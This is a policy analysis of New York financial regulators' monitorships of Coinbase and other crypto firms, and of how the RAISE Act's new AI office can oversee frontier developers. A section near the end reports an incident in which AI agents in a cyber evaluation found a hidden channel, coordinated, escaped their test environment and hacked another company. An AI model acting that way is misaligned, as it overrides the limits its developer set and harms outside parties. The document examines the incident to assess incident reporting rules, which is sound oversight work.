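CoinDesk (2023) reported that DFS's superintendent, Adrienne Harris, said Coinbase had no functional compliance program that could "keep pace with its growth". If alerts rose in line with transactions, Coinbase would have needed about 25 times its January 2020 review capacity within 22 months. DFS found that the company could not predict the number of alerts or hire enough people to review them. Coinbase also relied on inadequate software for handling alerts until November 2021.

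Growth doesn't explain all of Coinbase's compliance problems, because the company had known about some of them since at least 2018. Its file on a retail customer often held little more than a copy of a photo ID, and before December 2020 it often opened retail accounts without an informed risk rating. Monitoring software can use these ratings to determine which transactions count as unusual, so a customer rated low-risk can move larger sums before the software raises an alert. If the rating is wrong, the software may never raise the alert, and hiring more people to review alerts doesn't help.

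A fraud in the spring of 2021 shows how little reviewers could have done. Somebody opened an account in a corporation's name, without its authority and without the identification that Coinbase's policy required. Coinbase then raised the account's daily withdrawal limit fiftyfold in response to an online form, although the account had never been active. In a single day, the fraudster moved more than $150 million into the account from the corporation's bank, converted it to cryptocurrency and sent it off the platform. Coinbase learned of this from the bank six days later. It helped law enforcement with an investigation that led to the recovery of the money, but its chance to stop the fraud had been when the account was opened or the limit was raised.

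### The contractors' reviews

Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to work through the alerts, and in April 2022 it told DFS that the backlog was gone. In March, its own quality reviews had already found serious problems with some of the contractors' work. In May it hired an audit firm to check three contractors that had closed about 73,000 alerts between them. More than half of the reviews in the firm's sample failed. The failure rate was 96% in a sample of 186 alerts of one type at one contractor, and 73% for one type of alert at another.

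The causes were fairly ordinary. Coinbase's training was not suited to such a large workforce, and the company did not properly track attendance. The contractors were supposed to check their own work but didn't always meet Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks. It eventually decided to re-review about 52,000 alerts. The backlog included possible cases of money laundering and drug trafficking.

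Coinbase's own staff noticed the bad reviews and the audit firm measured them. The monitor doesn't seem to have discovered them, although Coinbase did discuss them with the monitor before deciding to redo the larger batch of about 41,000. Even under the memorandum, Coinbase took some four months after its staff first found the problem to tell DFS about it, in July. It had been late before. In 2021 it reported a theft from about 6,000 customers' accounts to the US Secret Service in May but to DFS only in September, although DFS's rules allowed 72 hours.

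A monitor who only counted closed alerts in April 2022 would have concluded that the backlog was gone. A fairly small sample of 186 alerts was enough to check the quality of the work. If those alerts were selected randomly, the contractor's true failure rate for that kind of alert was almost certainly above 90%. An AI developer that uses contractors or software to close reports of misuse could also mistake closed reports for properly reviewed ones. Its monitor should recheck a random sample of closed cases before accepting that a backlog has been cleared.

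### Required spending on compliance

Under the settlement, Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and promised to spend at least another $50 million on improving its compliance program within 24 months. It had 60 days to consult the monitor and send DFS a plan and schedule for the spending. Once DFS had approved the plan, Coinbase had to report its spending every quarter. DFS could refuse to count spending outside the plan toward the $50 million, and it could take whatever was still unspent after two years, so Coinbase had little to gain from delay.

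A penalty takes money from a company without fixing its faulty controls, whereas required spending can pay for the repairs. Required spending also protects the compliance budget when business is bad. Coinbase's net revenue fell from $7.4 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2022, according to its 2023 annual report. The company cut its workforce in June 2022 and again in January 2023, the month of the settlement. Compliance would have been an obvious place to cut further. Coinbase could afford the commitment, since $25 million a year was less than 1% of its net revenue in 2023.

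This approach is weak because it measures spending rather than results. The money Coinbase spent on contractors was compliance spending too, and it had to redo much of their work. The order also set no spending baseline, so Coinbase may have spent some of the $50 million anyway.

Coinbase could count the monitor's fees toward its required compliance spending. This made the monitor cheaper for the company but left less money for staff and software. It also gave the monitor a financial interest in the spending plan, on which Coinbase had to consult it, although DFS had the final say. A better order for an AI developer would exclude the monitor's fees from the required spending and add a test of results, such as a maximum age for unreviewed misuse reports.

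### How the monitorship ended

The monitor's August 2022 report found that Coinbase had made progress but had more to do. A month earlier, more than 10,000 customers of Coinbase and its affiliates were still waiting for enhanced checks. Coinbase then drew up a further repair plan with the monitor, whose final report would evaluate the repairs it had helped to plan.

The consent order kept the monitor for another year, until January 2024, and let DFS extend the term at its sole discretion. At Deutsche Bank in 2017, DFS could extend the term only if the bank failed to cooperate. There seems to be no public record of whether DFS extended the term at Coinbase, or of when the monitor left. Without an extension, the monitorship would have lasted about 21 months, compared with six years at Standard Chartered. Coinbase's annual report for 2023 gives the end of 2024 as the deadline for the compliance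 spending, about a year after the monitor's scheduled term ended.

The evidence on whether the monitorship worked is mixed. In February 2024 Rabenn (2024), who had built Coinbase's financial crimes legal group, described the company's program to the House of Representatives as the "industry gold standard", but he was the company's own witness and had reason to praise it. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice Coinbase Europe Limited* concerns failures to monitor transactions properly between April 2021 and March 2025, in a system that Coinbase, Inc. ran for its European affiliate. That period includes the monitor's whole scheduled term. The DFS order doesn't specify whether the monitor's work covered services for affiliates, so the monitor may not have been responsible for checking that system.

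The fall in cryptocurrency prices makes the monitor's effect even harder to judge. Less trading probably meant fewer alerts, so the backlog would have been easier to control in 2022 with or without a monitor. DFS also did not limit how many new customers Coinbase could take on, although it had limited Ocwen's purchases of servicing rights. If business had boomed again, the order would not have required Coinbase to slow its growth until its reviewers caught up.

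### Robinhood Crypto, Block and Paxos

DFS used different arrangements in three other cryptocurrency settlements between 2022 and 2025.

| Company and date of order | Penalty | Required compliance spending | Review after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Crypto, August 2022 | $30 million | None known | Consultant for 18 months |
| Coinbase, January 2023 | $50 million | $50 million over two years | Existing monitor for one more year |
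| Block, April 2025 | $40 million | None | New monitor for one year |
| Paxos, August 2025 | $26.5 million | $22 million over 2025–2027 | Company's own reports for three years |

DFS did not explain these choices, and a change of leadership can't account for them, since Harris was superintendent throughout. The most important factors seem to have been whether the dangerous activity was still going on and whether an outside firm had already checked the repairs, but four cases are too few to be sure.

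Robinhood Crypto, part of the share-trading company Robinhood, was the first cryptocurrency company DFS penalized, according to Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto*. Vicens, Bednar and colleagues (2022) explain in *DFS Enters Consent Order with Robinhood Crypto* that the examination behind the case covered January to September 2019. By 2022 the main question was whether the company's fixes since then had worked, and JD Supra describes the consultant's task as an 18-month review of those fixes. Keeping Robinhood's existing consultant probably saved months of preparation because the firm already knew the company's systems, but the firm might end up reviewing its own work.

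Block's alert backlog had been even larger than Coinbase's, but it dated from 2018 to 2021, and New York was the last state to settle with the company over Cash App's past compliance, according to Claims Journal (2025). DFS credited Block with hiring more compliance staff and limiting the number of accounts a customer could open. The order mentions no outside firm that had tested these changes, which is the most likely reason for the monitor. A Russian criminal network of 25 to 30 people had opened 8,359 Cash App accounts, or roughly 300 each. A limit on what each account can send does little to restrain someone with 300 accounts, and an AI developer's usage limits have the same weakness. The monitor had to check a sample of transactions and assess whether Block's new measures would prevent another backlog. But it could start only after the April 2025 order, two and a half years after the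 period DFS had examined. A memorandum like Coinbase's could have allowed the monitor to start much sooner.

Paxos got the lightest treatment. Its $22 million included $3.1 million it had already spent in 2025, and it had to set aside the rest in yearly amounts that rose to $8.5 million for 2027. Coinbase needed DFS's approval for its spending plan and could lose unspent money, but Paxos's order contains neither condition. Paxos could also use the money to run its existing compliance program, not only to improve it. DFS did require a detailed status report within 90 days, in addition to regular progress reports.

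DFS had less need for a monitor at Paxos because it had already stopped the riskiest part of the company's business. In February 2023 it ordered Paxos to stop issuing Binance's digital currency, and Paxos ended its relationship with Binance. Paxos had also hired a consulting firm to review several years of past activity, and it shared the results with DFS as the work went on. The firm found that Paxos had failed to investigate 79 of the 188 information requests it received over two years. Such a damaging finding from the company's own consultant suggests that the review was fairly candid.

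Relying on Paxos's own reports carries some risk, because Paxos itself got into trouble by trusting Binance's assurances. Binance had said that Americans could not use its main exchange, and in 2019 Paxos did not test the claim. After a press report cast doubt on it in October 2020, two Paxos employees with old Binance accounts logged in from New York and found they could trade. DFS can guard against a similar mistake because it can examine Paxos at any time and check the reports. A regulator without the power to examine an AI developer would have to take similar reports on trust.

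## The RAISE Act office as the law creates it

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer New York's RAISE Act. It is part of DFS and reports to the superintendent. DIGIT will collect reports, registrations and fees from AI developers and can write rules, but the law doesn't let it send in examiners, so it will also have to take much of what companies tell it on trust. The attorney general, who doesn't answer to DFS, will sue over the more serious violations.

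The legislature passed a first version of the law in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's frontier AI law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to JD Supra. The rewrite sends those reports to DFS instead. The New York and California laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The DFS office is one of the main remaining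 differences.

### Who the law covers

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces all of article 44-B of the General Business Law. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

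The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use should easily meet that condition. New York universities are exempt when they do academic research, and so is Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause that lets the attorney general seek penalties names only large developers. A smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

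The threshold measures computing power rather than danger, so some powerful models could fall below it as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. The office can recommend a new threshold in the annual report it must send to the governor and legislative leaders starting in 2028, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

### The safety framework

Section 1421 requires a large developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it online and comply with it. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so in one of three ways:

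- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger before releasing the model, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which someone could copy to run it elsewhere) and address the risk that a model used internally could get around the company's oversight.

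The law lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover but leaves most of the standards to the developer. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model before release, while another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release a model without outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although the requirement to describe each subject "in detail" works against this. DFS negotiates the promises in its consent orders, but the AI office does not approve frameworks, and developers don't have to submit them unless the office makes a rule requiring it.

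Developers can also change their frameworks, which they must review every year. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that found a promised test inconvenient could apparently drop the promise, release its model and explain the change up to a month later. It would still be liable for any breach before the change.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. This preserves evidence for a later lawsuit, but no clause lets the office read the full version.

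### Incident reports and internal-use summaries

Under section 1422, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

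The office can also adopt a rule that accepts a federal reporting standard as a substitute, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option would send the office copies of its federal reports, and breaking the federal standard would also violate the New York law.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer asks for another reasonable schedule and the office agrees. These summaries could be the most useful documents the office receives because, as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

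How useful the summaries are will depend on the developers. A company that rarely assesses its internal use will have little to summarize, and the law doesn't set how often it must do so. The office also has no right to see the assessment behind a summary. Because an AI developer writes the summary itself, it could keep a warning from the office more easily than Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ kept PwC's warning from DFS.

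### The disclosure statement and the fees

Section 1428 is the part of the law most like a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The codified section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* in the New York General Business Law, requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

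The office can require further information in the statement, but the law gives it no grounds for refusing a statement. A developer that files a complete and truthful statement and pays its share has met the condition, whatever the office thinks of its safety record. By contrast, DFS can turn down a BitLicense applicant it considers unfit.

DFS divides the cost of administering the law among large developers in "pro rata shares", but the statute gives no formula. The choice of formula could matter a lot to smaller companies. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers shared it equally, each would pay $2 million. If DFS divided the cost by revenue instead, a developer with 1% of the group's combined revenue would pay $100,000. Either way, the amount of money the office receives doesn't depend on the annual state budget. But the fees cover only the cost of administering this law,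 so the office could hardly use them to pay examiners unless it also had the power to examine.

Section 1429 lets the office write rules to implement the law. The office can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including further information after an incident and copies of their frameworks, but none of these examples involves an inspection.

### Two enforcers

The attorney general can sue a large developer under section 1427 for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how serious it is. The clause covers a developer that:

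- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

At these rates, it would take fourteen violations to reach the $40 million that Block paid DFS. The total penalty will depend on how courts count violations. If a developer skips a promised test on five models, a court could treat this as one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or as five, with penalties of up to $13 million in total.

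The office has a much smaller power. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day its disclosure statement is missing or remains false. A full year of these charges would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue. The office can also collect unpaid assessments, but the law adds no surcharge for paying late. The attorney general could probably also sue over a missing disclosure statement, because it is a document developers have to send.

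DFS examined, investigated and negotiated with the banks itself, so the people who settled a case could draw on what the examiners had found. Under the RAISE Act, the office receives the reports, but the attorney general brings the lawsuits. The office must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general but can decide not to. The two agencies will need to work closely together, particularly on breaches of a framework, because someone has to compare a company's promises with its conduct to notice them.

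Employees are the most likely people to notice dangerous activity at AI companies. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James encouraged them to report it confidentially (Fearn, 2026, *New York Attorney General Urges AI Whistleblowers to Come Forward*). The first version of the law banned retaliation against employees who reported serious risks, according to National Law Review. The final version has no such clause, although other laws may protect these employees.

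### DFS's powers over banks and AI developers

The table compares what DFS can do to a bank with what its AI office can do to a large frontier developer.

| Power | DFS over a bank | The office over a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| License and revocation | Can refuse a license; can revoke a foreign bank's license or suspend its activities | Requires a disclosure statement; no power to refuse or revoke it |
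| Examination | Whenever the superintendent judges it necessary, and usually at least once a year | None |
| Document demands | Examiners can inspect the books, with a daily forfeit for refusal | Can require the reports and filings in the law and its rules; no subpoena |
| Orders | Can order a bank to explain a violation, stop unsafe practices or restore its capital | No power to order a change in how a developer works |
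| Penalties | Up to $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation, and up to $250,000 a day or 1% of assets for the worst | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus unpaid assessments |
| Fees | Charges the industry for supervision | Charges large developers pro rata shares |
| Confidentiality | Examination reports are exempt from subpoena; the superintendent can publish them in the public interest | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests; the annual report covers incidents only in anonymous, combined form |

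Article 44-B contains no clause providing for examinations, subpoenas, revocation or monitors. The office can ask questions, since each disclosure statement must name three people to receive inquiries, but no clause requires them to answer.

DFS can inspect how a bank protects itself against a frontier model, but its AI office can't inspect the company that built the model. In 2026 the agency issued guidance to the companies it regulates on the cyber risks of frontier AI models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) told them to expect questions about the guidance in examinations.

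The confidentiality rules also differ. The RAISE Act exempts reports to the office only from New York's public records law, not from subpoena, so someone suing a developer could try to obtain an incident report through the courts. Some company lawyers may keep the reports short and guarded for this reason. The exemption for internal-use reports cites section 1421, apparently by mistake, since the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption, but the legislature could easily correct the reference.

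### How the office has started

On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and used to head compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits an office that will mostly collect and check filings, but the office will also need people who can judge whether a developer's risk assessment is technically sound.

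The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On November 17, Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead enforcement of the law. The unit was still hiring. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division.

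ASSET will have plenty of other work. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety among the unit's subjects. The unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots and suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and intimate images. These subjects are likely to produce complaints from identifiable victims, which could easily take priority over a case against a developer that quietly skipped a safety test. But the unit will also provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the attorney general's office, so it may develop the skills a framework case would need.

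The state is also setting up the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will independently test frontier systems and train safety experts, according to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. Hochul first announced the center in January 2026, with a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others. It will be based at Binghamton University and bring together more than 80 researchers, as Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports, and it will evaluate safety frameworks as well as models.

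The center could give the office technical help that the office would struggle to hire. The center's researchers could test a released model and compare the results with the developer's transparency report. But article 44-B gives neither the center nor the office a right to test unreleased models, so they would need the developer's permission.

### Sharing reports with other states

New York will soon hold safety reports that most other states don't receive. Narayan proposes that the state share them through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would give states a secure channel for confidential reports without a new law. The RAISE Act allows at least the sharing itself. Section 1422 lets the office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and the office can consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national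 security when it does.

Financial regulators already cooperate this way. New York and Wyoming agreed in 2026 to coordinate oversight of virtual currency companies that operate in both states, according to PYMNTS's *New York and Wyoming Join Forces to Regulate Crypto Market* (2026). An AI model available in New York is usually available in Wyoming too, so a serious incident reported to New York could matter just as much to Wyoming officials.

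Confidentiality would be the main difficulty. The RAISE Act exempts shared reports from New York's public records law, but it can't exempt copies held by another state from that state's law. The office would need written agreements with the states receiving the reports, and perhaps a rule against downloading the reports. It must also take reasonable precautions to limit access to the internal-use summaries to authorized staff, which becomes harder with each additional state.

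Even so, sharing the reports with other states seems worth trying, since it would cost much less than having each state build its own reporting system. The office could begin with incident reports, which other states have the clearest need to see, and add the more sensitive summaries once the channel had proved secure. Sharing would not make the reports more accurate, though, and a misleading summary could reach officials in several states who have no way to check it.

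### Would the July 2026 incident count?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The RAISE Act, which was not yet in force, would have required OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours only if it met one of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

| Definition | Does the July incident meet it? |
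|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Almost certainly not, without a death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Very unlikely |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control seems likely, but almost certainly not, without a death or injury |
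| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

It would be a stretch to claim that a catastrophic risk had materialized, as the second definition requires. The agents did carry out a cyberattack and escape their developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophic risk. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing close to that scale is known to have happened.

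That leaves the fourth definition, which requires no injury. According to Narayan, the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another but found an unintended way to communicate, then worked together to reach the internet. Isolation was one of OpenAI's controls, and the agents got around it. It is harder to say whether they used "deceptive techniques." Disguising messages or hiding activity from a monitor would be deception, but finding an open channel nobody had noticed might not be.

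OpenAI could also have relied on the exception for evaluations, since it had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity and so expected the agents to attempt hacking. The exception probably wouldn't apply, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the use of deception against the developer. A test of hacking skill inside a closed environment doesn't seem to have been designed for that. But a company with 72 hours to decide whether to file a report might well choose the reading that lets it avoid filing.

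The last condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that can coordinate an escape and break into another company's systems are fairly good evidence of it, since the same abilities could do far more damage against a hospital or a power grid. The incident arguably meets the fourth definition if the agents concealed their actions, and probably meets none of the definitions if they didn't.

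The first version of the law would have covered the escape more easily. JD Supra's summary of that version includes autonomous model behavior and control failures among the reportable incidents, if they caused critical harm or increased the risk of it. National Law Review's list includes the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Under either description, reportability would have depended mainly on how much the escape increased the risk, and deception would not have mattered.

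The model's location is another obstacle. Most of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI had not released. The RAISE Act covers a model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover an internal model that a company builds and runs entirely in other states. The quarterly summaries could omit such a model for the same reason, although they are supposed to cover internal use.

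If the law covered the model, the next summary might have mentioned the escape, up to three months later. The attorney general could also have sued if OpenAI had promised stronger isolation in its framework than the agents faced. The office could shorten the wait by using its rulemaking power to ask for prompt reports of escapes from test environments, whether or not anyone was hurt or deceived. Such a rule would probably apply often, since by September, according to Spangler, agents had broken out of supposedly sealed environments to hack other companies in several cases. Hugging Face could have reported the break-in too, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

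## Whether the office could get examiners or a monitor under present law

Article 44-B gives the office no right to inspect a developer, even if the office suspects that the developer was wrong to decide that an escape like the one in July 2026 isn't a critical safety incident. The office might still be able to use an inspection right in DFS's other laws or write one into a regulation. It could also try to obtain a monitor by settling a case, either its own or one that the attorney general brings. None of these routes is likely to put examiners inside a developer that nobody suspects of anything, but a monitor is possible, most plausibly through the attorney general.

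### Borrowing DFS's other powers

The superintendent runs DFS under the Financial Services Law. Section 301 of that law, *Powers of the superintendent* (2014) on the New York State Senate's site, gives the superintendent the powers conferred by the financial statutes "or any other law of this state". The RAISE Act is one such law, and the office it creates reports to the superintendent. So the law firm Alston & Bird is right to describe DFS as having direct regulatory authority over large AI developers, including those outside financial services. But section 301 only gathers powers that other statutes grant, and it doesn't extend the power to examine banks to a different kind of company.

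A better argument rests on Section 404 (Justia, *Powers of the Financial Frauds and Consumer Protection Unit*, 2025), which lets a DFS unit investigate anyone it reasonably suspects of misconduct under the banking or insurance laws, or under "other laws pursuant to which the superintendent has investigatory or enforcement powers". The RAISE Act lets the office penalize a missing or false disclosure statement. If that is an enforcement power of the superintendent, the unit can investigate misconduct under the RAISE Act too.

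Section 306, *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records* (New York State Senate, 2014), lets whoever conducts a DFS hearing or investigation subpoena witnesses, question them under oath and demand any documents the superintendent considers relevant. Refusing without just cause is a misdemeanor. The subpoena clause isn't confined to financial companies, and the legislature seems to have left it broad deliberately, since a later clause in the same section applies only to a "regulated person". *Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2014) limits that term to people regulated under the financial services, banking or insurance laws, which leaves out an ordinary AI developer.

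A developer would have three replies. The first is that the RAISE Act gives the penalty power to "the office", which it defines separately from the superintendent. This is probably the weakest, because an office inside a department normally acts under the department head's authority. A stronger reply is that the office can penalize only failures to file, false filings and unpaid fees, so an investigation based on that power might establish who owns a developer but not whether it skipped a safety test. A court might also limit "other laws" to financial laws, since the New York State Senate's *Declaration of policy* describes the superintendent's job as supervising financial products and their providers.

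The office has a stronger legal basis for demanding documents once it opens a penalty hearing, because section 306 covers hearings as well as investigations. The State Administrative Procedure Act also lets the officer presiding over a contested hearing issue subpoenas. The office could probably compel documents that show whether a disclosure statement was false, but the developer could ask a court to cancel a subpoena that went much further.

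DFS's harsher powers don't extend to enforcing the RAISE Act. Section 309, the New York State Senate's *Injunction to restrain violation of this chapter*, lets the superintendent ask a court to stop violations of the financial services, insurance and banking laws, but the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law. Section 408, in the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2014), allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each intentional fraud involving a financial product and up to $1,000 for other violations of the Financial Services Law. A chatbot isn't a financial product, though if a developer also sold payment services or loans, DFS's ordinary powers could cover that part of its business.

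The office could therefore use borrowed powers to get some documents and sworn testimony, if it already had grounds for suspicion or a hearing under way. Those powers would not give it examiners, who can inspect without grounds for suspicion, and none of these sections provides for a monitor. A subpoena also can't obtain the results of a test like the one that exposed Standard Chartered's faulty detection rules unless someone has already run it.

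### Requiring audits by regulation

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad and notes that California's law gives its agency nothing similar. The section also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and its list of examples is expressly not exhaustive.

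The best argument for an audit rule is that the office can't tell whether reports are accurate unless somebody checks them, so checking them is part of implementing the law. But an incomplete list of "reporting" requirements allows for more reporting requirements, and an audit is a different kind of duty because it obliges the developer to hire a firm, open its systems and pay for the work. An inspection by DFS staff is even further from anything on the list.

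A developer that challenged an audit rule would rely on *Boreali v. Axelrod*, a 1987 decision of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. That year, the state's Public Health Council had used its authority over "any matters affecting" public health to ban smoking in schools, hospitals, stores, banks, taxis and many other indoor places. The court accepted that the legislature could delegate such broad authority, but it struck down the whole code because the council had made policy choices that belonged to elected representatives. It based this conclusion on four circumstances, which New York courts have since used as a test.

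**Weighing costs against benefits.** The council had exempted bars, conventions and restaurants with fewer than 50 seats, and it offered waivers for financial hardship. None of these exceptions was related to health. The council was weighing health against business costs without guidance from the legislature. An AI audit rule would be most vulnerable to the same objection if the office wrote its own exemptions, such as one for developers with revenue only slightly above $500 million. A rule covering every large frontier developer would adopt the line the legislature drew. The office would still have to decide how much checking is worth its cost, and article 44-B has no formula for that.

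**Filling in details or starting afresh.** The court said the council "wrote on a clean slate". The office starts with a detailed statute, which helps it, but some of the detail works against an audit rule. Section 1421 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but lets them decide how much outside assessment to use. A compulsory audit would replace their choice with the office's.

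**Failed attempts in the legislature.** Legislators had introduced about 40 smoking bills since 1975 without passing one through both houses, and the court took this as a sign that the question was still theirs to settle. The history of the RAISE Act may be worse for an audit rule than a string of failed bills. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent third-party audit among the duties in the version Hochul approved that December. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* describes yearly independent reviews in the bill that passed in June 2025. The 2026 rewrite replaced the entire article and contains no audit requirement. If these accounts are right, a developer could argue that the legislature considered this very requirement and removed it.

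**Special expertise.** The council used no special medical knowledge to decide where people could smoke. DFS knows a great deal about auditing compliance programs and has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, but its AI office is new and still knows little about frontier models. A rule based on technical work, such as a standard way to measure whether a misuse filter works as described in the framework, would fare better on this factor than one that only requires hiring an auditor.

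The test is less strict than it sounds. In *Matter of NYC C.L.A.S.H.* (2016), the Court of Appeals called the test's factors "essentially guidelines" that courts need not weigh evenly, and upheld a smoking ban that the state parks office had adopted for some of its land. Opponents pointed to 24 failed bills on outdoor smoking. The court replied that only three had passed even one house, and that legislators might have thought the parks office already had the authority. The ban was also narrow. It covered seven small parks in New York City, and together with the other restricted areas it would affect less than 5% of the park system.

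DFS has won a case of this kind. It amended Regulation 187, which covers the sale of life insurance and annuities, to require anyone recommending a policy to act in the customer's best interest. Insurance agents sued and won in a lower appeals court in 2021, but the Court of Appeals reversed the decision on October 20, 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *New York's High Court Upholds Insurance Regulation Opposed by Agents* (2022). The agents had argued that DFS was making policy and that terms such as "best interest" were too vague. The court answered that the terms had accepted legal meanings and that the rule "fills in the details of the legislature's pre-stated policy", as National Law Review's *NYS DFS scores Big Win in New York Court of Appeals* (2022) reports.

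That ruling shows that DFS can regulate how a company behaves as well as what it files. It is of limited help to the AI office, because DFS was regulating licensed agents in an industry it and its predecessor had supervised for generations. National Law Review places the decision in a line of insurance cases that goes back nearly 45 years. The RAISE Act office has no such history, and the legislature's stated policy in article 44-B is mostly about disclosure.

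An audit rule would therefore probably fail in court, and an inspection rule almost certainly would. A reporting rule should survive, and the office could get quite a lot out of one. It could require developers to send:

- their complete frameworks, without the redactions allowed in the public version;
- the full risk assessments behind the quarterly summaries;
- any report they have received from an outside evaluator;
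- a signed yearly statement, with evidence, of whether they kept each promise in their framework.

DFS already requires a yearly statement of this kind from banks and insurers under its cybersecurity rule. If an AI developer signed a false one, the attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. Likewise, the office could make developers report whether they can shut a model down, but it would need a new law to make them build the "kill switch" that Hochul, according to Spangler, said the state could look into.

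In *Boreali*, the court declined to save the acceptable parts of the smoking code because the council had designed it as a single balanced scheme. If the office wanted to try an audit requirement anyway, it should adopt that requirement as a separate rule, so that it would keep the reports if a court struck down the audit requirement.

### Is the disclosure statement a license?

Section 1428 resembles a licensing law because a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to operate in New York. The State Administrative Procedure Act defines a license broadly enough to include a registration "or similar form of permission required by law". It also lets agencies suspend a license immediately when public safety urgently requires it. A lawyer for the office could combine these provisions into an ambitious argument that the office can suspend a dangerous developer's filing.

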